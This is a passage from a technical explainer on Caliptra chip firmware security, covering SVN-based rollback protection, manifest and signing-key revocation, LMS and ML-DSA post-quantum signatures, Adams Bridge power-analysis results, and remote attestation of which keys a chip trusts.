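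Raising the SVN can also disable a stolen manifest key. If the endorsement covers the SVN, a thief who holds only manifest keys can't raise the SVN. A vendor whose keys leak at SVN 6 can endorse new keys at SVN 7, and once the fuses require 7, the chip rejects the old endorsement. The vendor has to change the keys and the SVN together, because if it endorses the leaked keys again at SVN 7, the thief can copy the new endorsement from the published manifest.

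CHIPS Alliance leaves the endorsement's exact coverage to "policy", so a vendor should confirm that its signing tool includes the SVN. If the endorsement omitted the SVN, the thief could write a higher one into the file.

The MCU's ROM burns the minimum SVN into fuses. The CHIPS Alliance document contradicts itself on when this happens. According to its overview, the operator chooses when to commit to a new minimum, but in its boot sequence the ROM burns the fuse as soon as Caliptra has authenticated a manifest with a higher SVN. If the boot sequence is right, a single boot at SVN 7 permanently rules out SVN 6, so it is safer to try the new manifest on one machine before sending it to the rest. The document describes the same automatic step for Caliptra's own firmware, which would remove the trial period that the main specification gives operators.

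Because the burn is automatic, someone with stolen firmware-signing keys could endorse a manifest with SVN 128 and use up the whole counter in one boot. A typing error at the vendor could do the same. Another fuse field holds the highest SVN that the chip accepts in a manifest. CHIPS Alliance describes the field's purpose in a single line, but it would prevent this damage. With the limit at 20, for example, the chip would reject the manifest with SVN 128. The vendor should find out whether it can raise the limit later, because otherwise the limit also caps genuine increases.

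The fuse that turns off the SVN check for Caliptra's firmware turns it off for the manifest too. CHIPS Alliance tells vendors never to burn this fuse on production chips.

Version 1 chips have no dedicated fuses for the manifest's SVN. The runtime specification proposed using 32 bits of an existing field meant for the manufacturer's identifier.

### What a thief can do with each kind of key

The table compares stealing the vendor's manifest keys with stealing its firmware-signing keys. It assumes the vendor has to sign the list and that the endorsement covers the SVN and the flags.

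| | Manifest keys | Firmware-signing keys |
|---|---|---|
| Approve altered MCU firmware or other images | Yes | Yes |
| Sign altered Caliptra firmware | No | Yes |
| Endorse new manifest keys | No | Yes |
| Waive the vendor's signature on the list | No | Yes |
| Choose the manifest's SVN | No | Yes |
| Vendor's response | Endorse new keys at a higher SVN | Rotate to another slot and revoke the stolen keys |
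| Permanent cost | One of 128 SVN steps | One of four elliptic-curve slots |

In either case, the thief also needs owner signatures. If the chip has no owner hash, the thief can generate new owner keys and use them to sign a genuine Caliptra release and endorse new owner manifest keys. The thief can then sign the list as both vendor and owner. If the chip has an owner hash, the thief must also steal keys from the owner. If the vendor has waived its signature on the list, stolen owner manifest keys alone are enough.

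The "No" entries in the table may understate the risk of stolen manifest keys, because a thief can use those keys to approve altered MCU firmware. If the vendor handles revocation in that firmware, the thief could disable the vendor's reserve keys without forging any Caliptra firmware. The MCU's ROM can lock the vendor hash in use and all higher-numbered ones, but CHIPS Alliance warns that in the current version later firmware can still change the lock, so the MCU's firmware has to be trustworthy. Altered firmware could damage a hash and stop the chip from booting. It might also write the hash of the thief's own keys into an empty position, which would give the thief the powers in the right-hand column if the chip later selected that position. Until the hardware prevents later firmware from changing the lock, a vendor should guard its manifest keys almost as carefully as its firmware-signing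 keys.

### Withdrawing one image

Suppose an accelerator's manifest has SVN 6 and lists four images: the MCU's firmware, the memory controller's firmware, the firmware for links to other chips, and a diagnostic tool. The vendor learns that the diagnostic tool lets one customer read another's data and decides to withdraw the tool completely.

1. The vendor deletes the tool's entry, which leaves three images on the list, and raises the manifest's SVN to 7.
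2. The vendor endorses the manifest again with its firmware-signing keys, because the SVN has changed, and signs the shorter list with its manifest keys. The owner does the same with its own keys. Caliptra's firmware and the other three images stay as they are.
3. The operator sends the new manifest to a running chip with a command called VERIFY_AUTH_MANIFEST, which checks a manifest without installing it.
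4. The operator puts the manifest into storage and restarts one machine from power-off, followed by the rest.
5. On each machine, Caliptra accepts the manifest, and the MCU's ROM raises the minimum in the fuses from 6 to 7. If the MCU's firmware then requests authorization for the diagnostic tool, Caliptra refuses.

Caliptra checks an image only when the chip loads it, so a copy of the tool that is already running keeps running until the restart. The vendor also has to make sure the MCU's firmware can finish booting without the tool. If it can't, the vendor can release corrected MCU firmware and put its hash in the same new manifest.

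Deleting the entry would have been enough if nobody could tamper with the machine's storage. The table shows, once the machine has booted with the new manifest, what protection the other measures add against an intruder who can tamper with that storage.

| Intruder's attempt | Entry deleted | SVN also raised | Manifest keys also replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the tool under the new list | Refused | Refused | Refused |
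| Put the old manifest back and load the tool | Accepted | Refused | Refused |
| Sign a list that includes the tool, using both parties' stolen old manifest keys | Accepted | Accepted | Refused |

Where the table shows that an old or forged manifest is refused, Caliptra rejects the whole manifest and the MCU's firmware doesn't start. The intruder can therefore still cause an outage, which lasts until the operator restores the right file.

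If the vendor had only wanted to replace the tool with a corrected version, it would have kept the identifier and changed the hash. The old version would then fail with a hash mismatch.

### Minimum versions for single images

Raising the manifest's SVN blocks every older manifest, even if only one image had a flaw. An operator that wants to return to an earlier release of the link firmware then needs a new manifest that includes it. CHIPS Alliance offers an optional alternative, a 1,024-byte table inside the MCU's firmware that gives each image its own version number and minimum version. The MCU's ROM burns the minimums into small fuse fields, and the MCU's firmware checks each image's version number against its fuse field before loading the image.

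These fields have much less room than the manifest's counter. Each is 4 bytes, and CHIPS Alliance recommends storing three copies of every bit, so that a burned bit still counts if one copy reads as 0. With three copies, each field can count at most ten steps. Images that the vendor always updates together can share a field.

The table can't replace the manifest's SVN. If the MCU's firmware contains no table, the chip skips the checks on individual images, even if their minimums are already in the fuses. An intruder could therefore avoid these checks by restoring an old manifest together with MCU firmware that predates the table. To prevent this, the vendor should raise the manifest's SVN in the first release that contains the table.

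## The addition of post-quantum signatures

A large enough quantum computer could work out a signer's private key from the public key, which would make elliptic-curve signatures unsafe. Caliptra can therefore also check a post-quantum signature, which should withstand both ordinary and quantum computers. This check was optional in version 1. Version 2.0 required it and let the vendor choose between two schemes, LMS and ML-DSA.

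### Why a key in fuses is an early concern

According to CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge Hardware Specification*, today's quantum computers are still far from being able to break elliptic-curve keys. Most software can wait, because an update can replace its signature scheme, but a chip's first signature check can't be changed this way because it runs from ROM and depends on a hash in the fuses. The US National Security Agency's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) treats firmware signatures as urgent because the algorithm that checks them often stays the same for the life of the system.

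Suppose a vendor sells a chip in 2027 that checks only elliptic-curve signatures, and the chip stays in service until 2036. In 2034, an attacker gets access to a quantum computer that can break those signatures. The attacker takes the public key from any firmware file, computes the private key and signs malicious firmware. The vendor can revoke that key and move to the next slot, but the first release signed with the new key contains the new public key, so the attacker can repeat the calculation. Four key slots would only delay the attacker. According to NSA, longer elliptic-curve keys wouldn't solve the problem either.

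The vendor hash in the fuses doesn't have this weakness. It uses SHA-384, which NSA includes in its list of quantum-resistant algorithms.

### The CNSA 2.0 dates

That list is the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0). It applies to National Security Systems, which are US government systems that handle classified information or support military and intelligence work. Other buyers don't have to follow it, but a chip vendor that wants to sell to both groups has a reason to build one compliant design.

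For firmware signatures, CNSA 2.0 allows ML-DSA-87, LMS and XMSS (a hash-based scheme similar to LMS). It doesn't allow SLH-DSA, the post-quantum scheme that OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip uses.

The dates below come from three sources. The consultancy Encryption Consulting summarizes the schedule for software and firmware signing. The conference talk *Why “Adams Bridge” Leaks* (Saarinen, 2025) quotes the government policy for new products. A presentation by an NSA official (Stern, 2026) gives the dates for whole systems.

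| Date | Requirement for National Security Systems |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Support and prefer LMS or XMSS for signing software and firmware |
| January 1, 2027 | Use CNSA 2.0 algorithms in all new products and services, unless an exception or waiver applies |
| 2030 | Use only the CNSA 2.0 schemes for signing software and firmware; make all equipment capable of quantum resistance |
| 2031 | Make all systems quantum-resistant |

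Encryption Consulting gives 2035 as the deadline for everything except software and firmware. Stern gives 2031 for all systems, and lists 2035 as the date NIST, the US standards institute, has proposed for disallowing quantum-vulnerable public-key algorithms. Vendors should plan for 2031, because Stern speaks for the agency that sets the rules.

The 2027 date is the most pressing for chip designers because the policy explicitly covers cryptography that protects updates, and a vendor has to finish a chip's ROM long before the chip goes on sale.

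Caliptra 2.x always checks an elliptic-curve signature alongside the post-quantum one. A vendor with national security customers should therefore confirm that NSA accepts this combination after 2030.

### From an optional signature to a required one

In version 1, the vendor could set a fuse to require LMS signatures from both the vendor and the owner, in addition to elliptic-curve signatures. If the vendor left the fuse blank, the chip relied on elliptic-curve signatures alone.

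CHIPS Alliance's ROM specification for Caliptra 2.1 has no such setting. It defines only two types of firmware file, both with elliptic-curve keys, and adds ML-DSA keys in one and LMS keys in the other. The main specification still describes ML-DSA as optional, but it is optional only in that the vendor can choose LMS instead.

A two-bit fuse setting selects the post-quantum scheme the ROM accepts. The choice applies to both the vendor and the owner because a firmware file has a single type. If the vendor chooses LMS, the owner needs an LMS key too.

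Signing tools must write a number into the file to identify the type of post-quantum signature, but the main specification and the ROM specification give different numbers. The main specification uses 1 for LMS and 2 for ML-DSA, while the ROM specification uses 1 for ML-DSA and 3 for LMS. Under the ROM specification's numbering, a tool that follows the main specification would label an LMS file as ML-DSA. The ROM specification is the safer guide because it describes the code that reads the number.

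The ROM applies the two-signature rule to some commands as well as to firmware. For example, to unlock debugging on a production chip in subsystem mode, an engineer asks the chip for a random challenge and returns it with an elliptic-curve signature and an ML-DSA signature. CHIPS Alliance specifies ML-DSA here even for chips that use LMS for firmware. ML-DSA suits this use because the vendor must sign each unlock request separately, and every LMS signature would use up a one-time key.

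### What an attacker gains from one key

The ROM rejects firmware unless both of the vendor's signatures are valid. The table shows how this affects attackers with different resources when the chip has no owner hash and the vendor has not revoked any of the keys involved.

| What the attacker has | Forged firmware | Signature that still protects the chip |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen elliptic-curve key | Rejected | Post-quantum |
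| A quantum computer | Rejected | Post-quantum |
| A stolen post-quantum key | Rejected | Elliptic-curve |
| A mathematical break of the post-quantum scheme | Rejected | Elliptic-curve |
| A quantum computer and a stolen post-quantum key | Accepted | None |
| A stolen key of each kind | Accepted | None |

The elliptic-curve signature is useful because the newer schemes might have flaws. ML-DSA in particular relies on mathematical problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers have studied for less time than elliptic curves. Saarinen reports that the French and German cybersecurity agencies, among others in Europe, recommend combining ML-DSA with a classical scheme. According to CHIPS Alliance, a more practical reason to keep elliptic curves is that existing industry and government rules still require classical cryptography during the transition.

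A vendor should still respond to the theft of a single key, because an attacker can combine keys from different thefts. Someone who steals the elliptic-curve key from slot 0 this year and the ML-DSA key from slot 2 next year can sign firmware if the vendor has revoked neither.

Once a quantum computer can break elliptic curves, only the vendor's post-quantum signature still protects the firmware. Revoking elliptic-curve keys no longer helps, and an attacker who steals a single post-quantum key can forge firmware.

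The rule also makes key loss more harmful. If a fire destroys every copy of the vendor's ML-DSA keys, the vendor can't sign another release for chips that use the current list of keys, even if all its elliptic-curve keys survive.

### How LMS signs a file

LMS builds signatures entirely from a hash function. Its basic unit is a one-time key, which can safely sign only one message. Caliptra uses a version of LMS with 24-byte hashes. The signer divides the message's hash into 48 digits, each from 0 to 15, and adds a three-digit checksum, for a total of 51 digits.

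For each of the 51 positions, the signer picks a secret random value and hashes it 15 times in a row. The 51 final values together determine the one-time public key. To sign a digit, the signer reveals the value after that many hashes. For the digit 9, the signer reveals the value after nine hashes, and the verifier hashes it six more times. The verifier then checks that the final values for all 51 positions produce the public key.

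Anyone can hash a revealed value further, so a forger could turn the 9 into a 10 or a 12. The checksum prevents this because it falls when any message digit rises. To make the checksum match, the forger would have to lower at least one of its digits, which means running the hash function backward.

This protection fails if the signer signs two different messages with the same one-time key. Suppose a position has the digit 9 in one message and 4 in the other. The forger has the value after four hashes and can produce any digit from 4 up. The same happens at other positions, including those of the checksum. The forger can then try many variants of a malicious file until they find one whose digits they can all produce, and attach a valid signature without knowing the private key.

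A single one-time key would be useless for a product with regular updates, so LMS combines many of them in a tree. The signer hashes the one-time public keys in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash is left at the top. This top hash goes into the LMS public key. Caliptra's trees have a height of 15, so each contains

2¹⁵ = 32,768 one-time keys.

A signature states which one-time key the signer used and includes the 15 neighboring hashes that the verifier needs to recalculate the top of the tree. Its size follows from these parts:

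- number of the one-time key: 4 bytes
- one-time signature: 4 + 24 + 51 × 24 = 1,252 bytes
- type of tree: 4 bytes
- neighboring hashes: 15 × 24 = 360 bytes

Each signature is 1,620 bytes long. A taller hash tree would allow more signatures but make each one longer, so CHIPS Alliance chose a height of 15 as a compromise.

### Keeping count of one-time keys

A vendor has 32 trees, one for each LMS key slot, and can make 32 × 32,768 = 1,048,576 signatures. An owner has one tree and can make 32,768. A tree lasts almost 90 years at one signature a day, but less than 11 months at 100 a day, which could happen if an automated system signs every test build. A vendor can avoid using up its trees this quickly by signing test builds with separate test keys and saving the production keys for releases.

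For most vendors, accidentally reusing a one-time key is a bigger danger than running out of them. The signer has to record which keys it has used, and it must never lose or rewind that record. If a vendor restores its signing device from a backup with an outdated counter, the device will sign the next release with a key it has already used. NSA therefore advises vendors to sign and keep count in hardware, and to make sure backup procedures can't cause reuse.

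A chip can't detect the reuse of a one-time LMS key, because it only verifies signatures and the checks in the ROM specification don't include a record of the one-time keys it has seen. But every LMS signature includes the number of its one-time key, so anyone who collects a vendor's releases can look for duplicates. A vendor should run this check before publishing. If it finds a reused number after publication, it should treat the whole tree of keys as compromised and revoke that slot.

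Two signing devices can't safely share a tree unless they coordinate every signature. NIST has standardized variants of LMS and XMSS in which one top-level tree authorizes further trees, but NSA doesn't allow these variants in National Security Systems. Caliptra's 32 slots offer a simpler solution, because each device can have its own tree and counter. The owner doesn't have this option, because the owner hash covers only one post-quantum key. According to CHIPS Alliance, the SoC can support more trees for the owner through device ownership transfer.

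### ML-DSA and the size of keys and signatures

ML-DSA has no counter and no practical limit on the number of signatures, so several devices can hold copies of one key. The NSA considers it reasonable for organizations that need more signatures than one LMS key can provide or that sign from several places. In December 2024 it still wanted vendors to start with LMS or XMSS, because vendors could already buy validated products for those schemes, while validated ML-DSA was not yet widely available.

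The disadvantage of ML-DSA is its size. The table gives the sizes in bytes from the ROM specification by CHIPS Alliance.

| Scheme | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve | 96 | 96 |
| LMS | 48 | 1,620 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 |

Choosing LMS doesn't make a Caliptra firmware file smaller, because the file always reserves enough space for ML-DSA. The fields for the vendor's and owner's post-quantum keys and signatures take up 14,440 of the preamble's 16,588 bytes. With LMS, 11,104 of those 14,440 bytes stay empty.

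The signer hashes the header with SHA2-384 for an elliptic-curve or LMS signature and with SHA2-512 for ML-DSA. The NSA doesn't currently allow HashML-DSA, a variant that builds the hashing step into the signature scheme. A vendor that must comply with CNSA 2.0 should check that its tool signs the hash with ordinary ML-DSA.

### How the choice affects revocation

LMS gives a vendor 32 post-quantum key slots instead of the four that ML-DSA allows. A thief who has stolen an elliptic-curve key and a post-quantum key needs both, so the vendor can shut the thief out by revoking either one. A vendor with only one elliptic-curve slot left could respond to another theft by moving to a new LMS key and keeping the elliptic-curve key. Only the LMS signature would then protect its chips from that thief, so this is a last resort for now. After quantum computers break elliptic curves, it would become the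 normal procedure, and a vendor with LMS could replace its post-quantum key many more times than one with ML-DSA.

Fewer than 32 LMS slots may be revocable. CHIPS Alliance recommends storing more than one copy of each revocation bit, but the reference fuse map has only 32 bits for LMS revocation, which is enough for 16 slots with two copies of each bit. According to an open note in the documentation, redundancy in the fuse hardware itself would solve this problem. A vendor should sign only with keys in slots 0 to 15 until it has confirmed that its chip can revoke slots 16 to 31.

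### Changing the scheme in the field

A vendor might want to switch schemes after its chips have shipped, for example if researchers find a flaw in ML-DSA. The main specification describes the fuse setting as programmable in the field, but changing the setting alone would stop the chip from booting, because an LMS list has a different hash from an ML-DSA list and the vendor can't change the hash in the fuses.

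In the CHIPS Alliance reference encoding, the setting can also change in only one direction, from ML-DSA to LMS, because one burned bit means ML-DSA and two mean LMS. In the same document, CHIPS Alliance recommends protecting the setting with an error-correcting code, which doesn't work for values that change after the first write. This suggests that vendors should treat the setting as permanent.

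A chip with the Caliptra Subsystem can still change schemes if the vendor has prepared for it, because each of the 16 positions for vendor hashes has its own scheme setting. The vendor could proceed as follows:

1. At the factory, the vendor burns the hash of a list with ML-DSA keys into position 0 and the hash of a list with LMS keys into position 1.
2. If ML-DSA becomes unsafe, the vendor signs its firmware with keys from the LMS list.
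3. The owner creates an LMS key and signs the same firmware.
4. The operator installs the new file and makes the chip select position 1 at the next cold boot, using whatever method the vendor has provided.

Step 3 can be an obstacle on a chip with an owner hash, because the owner's new key doesn't match the hash. If that hash is in ordinary fuses and the platform has no way to replace it, the chip can't switch.

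In passive mode, the vendor has to design its own equivalent of the second position. Version 1 chips can't switch to ML-DSA, because their ROM has no code for checking ML-DSA signatures.

### The Adams Bridge accelerator

ML-DSA involves far more arithmetic than LMS, so Caliptra 2.x has a dedicated circuit for it called Adams Bridge. The first version of Adams Bridge handled only ML-DSA. Adams Bridge 2.0, which CHIPS Alliance built into Caliptra 2.1, also handles ML-KEM key exchange.

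The current design takes up 0.1096 square millimeters in a 5-nanometer process, according to CHIPS Alliance. For comparison, the project expects all of Caliptra to take up less than one square millimeter.

*Adams Bridge Accelerator* (Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues, 2026) gives times of 26 microseconds for generating an ML-DSA key, 61 for signing and 31 for verifying, at a clock speed of 600 MHz. ML-DSA signs by trial and error, discarding a result and starting again if it might reveal something about the private key. Each attempt has a 26 percent chance of success, so a signature takes about four attempts on average. For version 1.0, Saarinen gives a minimum of 36,640 clock cycles and an average of 139,150, or 61 and 232 microseconds at 600 MHz, so the published signing time is probably the best case. About 1 percent of signatures need 16 or more attempts and take roughly a millisecond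 or longer.

The accelerator adds little to the boot time. At a cold boot, the ROM generates three ML-DSA key pairs for the chip's identity and signs two certificates. It verifies both of those signatures, as well as the vendor's and the owner's. These operations take about 0.7 milliseconds in total, using Saarinen's average signing time.

A firmware update can't change the circuit's function. If someone finds a hardware flaw after a chip has shipped, the vendor can only work around it in firmware or in the ROM of later chips.

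Saarinen found a problem of this kind in signature verification. The accelerator returns a 64-byte value, which firmware compares with part of the signature, because an attacker might glitch a single yes-or-no bit. But when the accelerator rejects a malformed signature early, it returns a constant. A forged signature containing that constant would pass the comparison for any file and any key. Caliptra's developers added a check for this case in March 2025. Saarinen argued that an attacker could try to glitch the new check, but he couldn't test this because the firmware was still unfinished. An attacker who succeeded would still need a valid elliptic-curve signature, so the two-signature rule limits the damage from a flaw in the newer scheme.

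### The 2025 power-analysis result

A circuit's power consumption depends slightly on the data it processes. In power analysis, an attacker makes many recordings of this consumption, called traces, and uses statistics to work out a secret from them.

Karabulut and Azarderakhsh (2025) recovered ML-DSA private keys from Adams Bridge with 10,000 traces. They describe this as the first side-channel attack on an industry-grade implementation of post-quantum cryptography. According to Saarinen, they attacked a version of the design from late October 2024, running on an Artix-7 chip on a CW305 test board. The Artix-7 is an FPGA, a chip that engineers can configure to behave like another circuit.

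The result shows that this early version leaked enough to reveal a key, but the same attack would probably be harder on a finished product. A test board gives a clean signal, while in a GPU or server processor, Caliptra is a tiny part of a large chip whose other circuits also draw power. CHIPS Alliance therefore considers protection necessary only against extremely resourceful attackers. It also warns that someone in the supply chain has almost unlimited time with a chip.

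The way Caliptra uses its identity keys makes traces harder to collect. The factory identity key and the local identity key each sign one certificate per cold boot, and the ROM erases each key after it signs. If an attacker gets one trace from each signature, collecting 10,000 traces of one key would take 10,000 cold boots.

### Countermeasures and leakage tests

Later versions of Adams Bridge include three kinds of protection:

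- Masking splits a secret into random parts, so that measuring any one part reveals nothing about the whole.
- Shuffling changes the order of operations at random, so that an attacker can't tell which operation a measurement belongs to.
- Constant-time design makes the duration of an operation independent of the secret.

To test such measures, engineers typically record one set of power traces with a fixed secret and another with a new random secret each time. If the two sets differ statistically, the power consumption depends on the secret. This is a leak, but it may not be enough for anyone to recover the key.

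In May 2025, Saarinen ran a test of this kind on versions 1.0 and 1.0.1 and found clear leakage with 11,000 simulated traces. The design masked only two steps of the signing calculation, and the strongest leakage came at the beginning, when the circuit loaded the unmasked private key. Key generation had no masking, because the developers considered it safe from the kind of attack that Karabulut and Azarderakhsh had used. Saarinen didn't recover a key, and he thought the design's speed might protect it in practice, because the circuit processes many bits at once, which makes it hard to learn much about any single bit. A simulation also has no electrical noise, so it reveals leaks that would be harder to measure on a real chip.

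In newer tests with up to one million traces, Bisheh-Niasar and colleagues found no remaining first-order leakage in the critical parts of the circuit. An attacker can detect first-order leakage by looking at each moment of a trace separately. An attacker who combines several moments may still find leakage, but usually needs many more traces. The newer tests used 100 times as many traces as the 2025 attack, which is strong evidence that the same attack would now fail on the parts tested. But all five researchers work for Microsoft, one of the companies that develop Caliptra, so an independent test would carry more weight. That test should include the loading of the private key, where Saarinen found the strongest leakage.

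Updates can't change the circuit, so a buyer needs to know which version of it is in the chip. The buyer should ask especially about chips based on Caliptra 2.0, which came out in April 2025, a few months after the attack and shortly before Adams Bridge 1.0.

### Which secrets are at risk

Power analysis can reveal only secrets that the chip uses. Caliptra checks firmware using the vendor's public key, the signature and the file, all of which an attacker can already read. The vendor's private signing key stays in the vendor's signing device, so even a perfect power-analysis attack on Caliptra wouldn't let anyone sign firmware as the vendor.

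The secrets at risk are those the chip creates for itself, such as the private keys behind its identity certificates. Caliptra 2.x derives ML-DSA identity keys on every chip, so a vendor can't avoid this risk by choosing LMS for its firmware.

| | Chip's ML-DSA identity key | Vendor's ML-DSA signing key |
|---|---|---|
| Where the private key is | Inside one chip | In the vendor's signing device |
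| What a thief can do | Forge certificates in that chip's name | Sign firmware for every chip that trusts the key, with a matching elliptic-curve key |
| Remedy | Stop trusting certificates from that key | Move to another slot and revoke the stolen key |

Karabulut and Azarderakhsh identify forged certificates as the main consequence of their attack. If the owner accepts only the local identities it has registered, an attacker who has stolen the factory identity key also needs the local identity key. If the verifier requires both post-quantum and elliptic-curve certificates, the attacker needs the matching elliptic-curve key as well.

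## What a remote party can learn about the keys a chip trusts

A chip's identity keys let a remote verifier, such as a cloud customer or the owner's security team, check the chip without reading its fuses. An attestation shows which vendor and owner keys were used to sign the running firmware. But as CHIPS Alliance specifies it, the attestation doesn't show which other vendor keys the chip would accept at its next cold boot.

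### The chain of certificates

A certificate is a signed statement about who or what holds a public key. In Caliptra, each key signs the certificate for the next one, as CHIPS Alliance's main specification describes.

| Key | What the key depends on | Who signs its certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Factory identity | The chip's secret in the fuses | The vendor's certificate authority |
| Local identity | The factory identity's secret and the owner's field entropy | Factory identity |
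| FMC key | The local identity's secret, the FMC's hash and the ROM's record of keys and settings | Local identity |
| Runtime key | The FMC's secret and the runtime firmware's hash | FMC key |
| Leaf key | The runtime firmware's secret and measurements from the rest of the chip | Runtime key |

If someone alters the FMC, the ROM derives a different FMC key and puts the new measurements into that key's certificate before the altered code runs. The altered FMC therefore can't get the genuine version's key or certificate. The FMC then measures the runtime firmware in the same way. A malicious FMC could certify a false description of the runtime firmware, so the verifier has to check the certificates in order, starting from the root.

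To prevent anyone from passing off an old attestation as new, the verifier sends a random number for the chip to sign with the leaf key. Caliptra allows the signature only if the measurements in the leaf certificate match the chip's current state.

The ROM issues its certificates in two versions, one with elliptic-curve signatures and one with ML-DSA signatures. CHIPS Alliance added ML-DSA leaf keys in version 2.1 of the runtime firmware. To protect against quantum computers, a verifier should require ML-DSA signatures all the way down to the leaf key.

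### What the ROM records about keys

According to CHIPS Alliance's ROM specification for version 2.1, the ROM records the following:

- the lifecycle state and whether debugging is open
- whether the fuse that turns off the SVN check is burned
- the slot numbers of the vendor's elliptic-curve and post-quantum keys
- the post-quantum algorithm
- the firmware's SVN and the minimum SVN in the fuses
- whether the owner hash came from fuses
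- the vendor's keys and the owner's keys
- the hash of the FMC

The verifier can read some of this directly from the FMC key's certificate, which contains both SVNs and flags for open debugging or an unfinished manufacturing state. The certificate combines the information about keys into a single hash, which the verifier checks by hashing the values it expects and comparing the results.

A verifier that doesn't know the slot numbers can try every combination. There are only 4 × 4 = 16 with ML-DSA and 4 × 32 = 128 with LMS. But the verifier must already know the vendor's and owner's keys, because it can't guess those. If someone the verifier doesn't know has signed the firmware as owner, the verifier can tell that the hash is wrong but can't identify the signer.

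The verifier also needs the exact layout of the hashed data, because a single wrong byte produces a different hash. The main specification and the ROM specification differ on this layout. For the certificate, the main specification still lists the setting that turned LMS on in version 1, while the ROM specification lists the algorithm type. The main specification also lists a hash of the vendor's public keys, while the ROM specification lists the keys that verified the firmware. A developer writing a verifier should therefore take the layout from the ROM code on the chip.

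If the owner flag is 0, the chip has no fused owner hash and may accept firmware from a different owner after a power-off. CHIPS Alliance doesn't specify the flag's value when the hash comes from an ownership record instead of fuses, so a verifier should ask the vendor how the flag is set on chips that use device ownership transfer.

### Two chips with the same key record

Neither specification lists the revocation masks among its measurements, and the signed report of Caliptra's measurement registers has no field for them.

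A thief has stolen a vendor's slot 0 keys. The vendor has released new firmware signed with slot 1, and an operator has installed it on two chips of the same model. The operator burned the masks on chip A but forgot chip B. Neither chip has an owner hash.

| | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor slots used at boot | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Firmware SVN and fuse SVN | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |
| Hash of the key information in the certificate | Same as chip B | Same as chip A |
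| Elliptic-curve and ML-DSA masks | 0001 and 0001 | 0000 and 0000 |
| Accepts the thief's firmware at the next cold boot | No | Yes |

The verifier can see the first three rows but not the last two. It knows that both chips booted with slot 1, but not that slot 0 is disabled on only one of them.

The SVN doesn't have this problem because the certificate contains both the firmware's SVN and the minimum SVN set in the fuses. If chip B had firmware SVN 4 and fuse SVN 3, the verifier would know that chip B could still go back to a release with SVN 3.

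The verifier can protect itself by refusing any attestation that shows slot 0. If the thief's forged firmware boots on chip B, the ROM records slot 0 before that firmware starts, and the firmware can't change the record. A customer's verifier would withhold the customer's data or decryption keys. But the firmware would still be running, and the thief could use the chip for any work that doesn't need the verifier's cooperation.

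The same gap affects the 16 positions for vendor hashes in the Caliptra Subsystem. The ROM records the vendor keys for the current boot, so the verifier doesn't learn which other lists the chip could select later.

A vendor could let a verifier check the masks by making a small addition to the MCU's ROM, which already reads them and passes them to Caliptra. The ROM could also hash the masks and store the hash in Caliptra as one of the eight measurements allowed before the runtime firmware starts. The verifier would compare this measurement with the hash of the masks it expects. The vendor has to add this before manufacture. Later firmware could record the masks instead, but then the verifier would have to trust that firmware to read them correctly.

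Caliptra's FIRMWARE_VERIFY command, which checks a firmware file without installing it, is a poor way for a remote party to learn which keys a chip trusts. An operator could submit a genuine slot 0 release and see whether it fails, but it might fail only because the chip booted from slot 1 and hitless updates must use the same slot. CHIPS Alliance also lists no signature in the command's response, so the remote party would have to trust the operator's report of the result.

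These conclusions come from the specifications. A verifier that depends on them should check the ROM and runtime source code for the release on the chip, in case the code measures or reports more than the documents describe.

### Versions that ran earlier

A hitless update can hide a problem. Suppose runtime firmware version B has a flaw that lets an intruder tamper with other parts of the chip. One chip goes directly from version A to C, and another goes from A to B to C. Both now run C, but an intruder's changes may remain in other parts of the chip that ran B.

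Caliptra therefore keeps two records of its firmware, one for the current version and one for every version since the last cold boot. Both are in measurement registers, which firmware can't set to a value of its choice. It can only add a measurement as follows:

new value = hash(old value, followed by the measurement)

At each hitless update, Caliptra clears the current record before adding the new version, but leaves the cumulative record in place. The table shows the results for the two chips, where H is the hash function and 0 is an empty register. The table omits the firmware manifest, which the FMC also records.

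| Versions run | Current record | Cumulative record |
|---|---|---|
| A, then C | H(0, C) | H(H(0, A), C) |
| A, then B, then C | H(0, C) | H(H(H(0, A), B), C) |

The verifier can't recover the versions from the cumulative record in the register, so it also needs a log of the updates. It repeats the calculation with the log's entries and compares the result with the register. The log needs no protection, because if someone deletes an entry, the result won't match the register.

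Even a malicious version B can't remove itself from the cumulative record. It could alter other measurements in Caliptra's memory, but CHIPS Alliance says this memory holds no executable code across the update. Version B therefore can't make version C give a false value for the register.

The cumulative record disappears at the next cold boot. If the chip that ran version B loses power and restarts with version C, it looks as if it never ran B. A verifier that needs a longer history has to collect attestations before each power-off and store them. The cumulative record doesn't help with revoked keys, because the vendor's slots and the owner's keys can't change between cold boots.

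CHIPS Alliance describes a similar record for other components on the chip, with a counter for restarts. Suppose a component starts with firmware A, restarts once, updates to firmware B and restarts twice more. The log needs only two entries, A at count 0 and B at count 2. The counter is now at 4, so the verifier can calculate the expected record from the sequence A, A, B, B, B.

### Whether a verifier can get the evidence

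The vendor's firmware has to make these records available outside the chip. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Common Commands*, which covers the MCU's external commands, lists the commands for retrieving an attestation and its log as optional. A chip could contain Caliptra and measure everything correctly without offering this way to get the results. Without the log, a verifier would have to guess which updates had taken place. A buyer who needs remote checks should ask the vendor whether the chip supports both commands.

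One form of attestation contains the values of all 32 measurement registers, a reset counter for each register, and the verifier's random number. It also contains a signature by the FMC key, which CHIPS Alliance describes as covering only the register values and the random number, so someone relaying the attestation might be able to change the counters.

Caliptra's runtime firmware also disables attestation if a reset interrupts one of its operations, because the firmware's internal state may be damaged. A missing attestation can therefore have an innocent cause, but the verifier has no evidence about the chip until attestation works again.

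### Revoking a chip's identity

Revoking a signing key and revoking an identity certificate have different effects.

| | Vendor's signing key | Chip's identity certificate |
|---|---|---|
| How to revoke it | Burn mask bits on each chip | Remove the certificate from a list of accepted ones, or publish its revocation |
| Who enforces the revocation | The chip's ROM | Each verifier |
| What loses trust | Firmware signed with that key | Attestations from that chip |
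| Effect on the chip | Rejects the firmware from the next cold boot | Keeps booting as before |
| Can someone undo it? | No | Yes, if the verifiers agree |

Revoking a certificate therefore can't shut down a chip. It helps only if the chip's user needs something from a verifier, such as a customer's data or access to a network. A verifier that never checks for revocations will keep accepting the chip.

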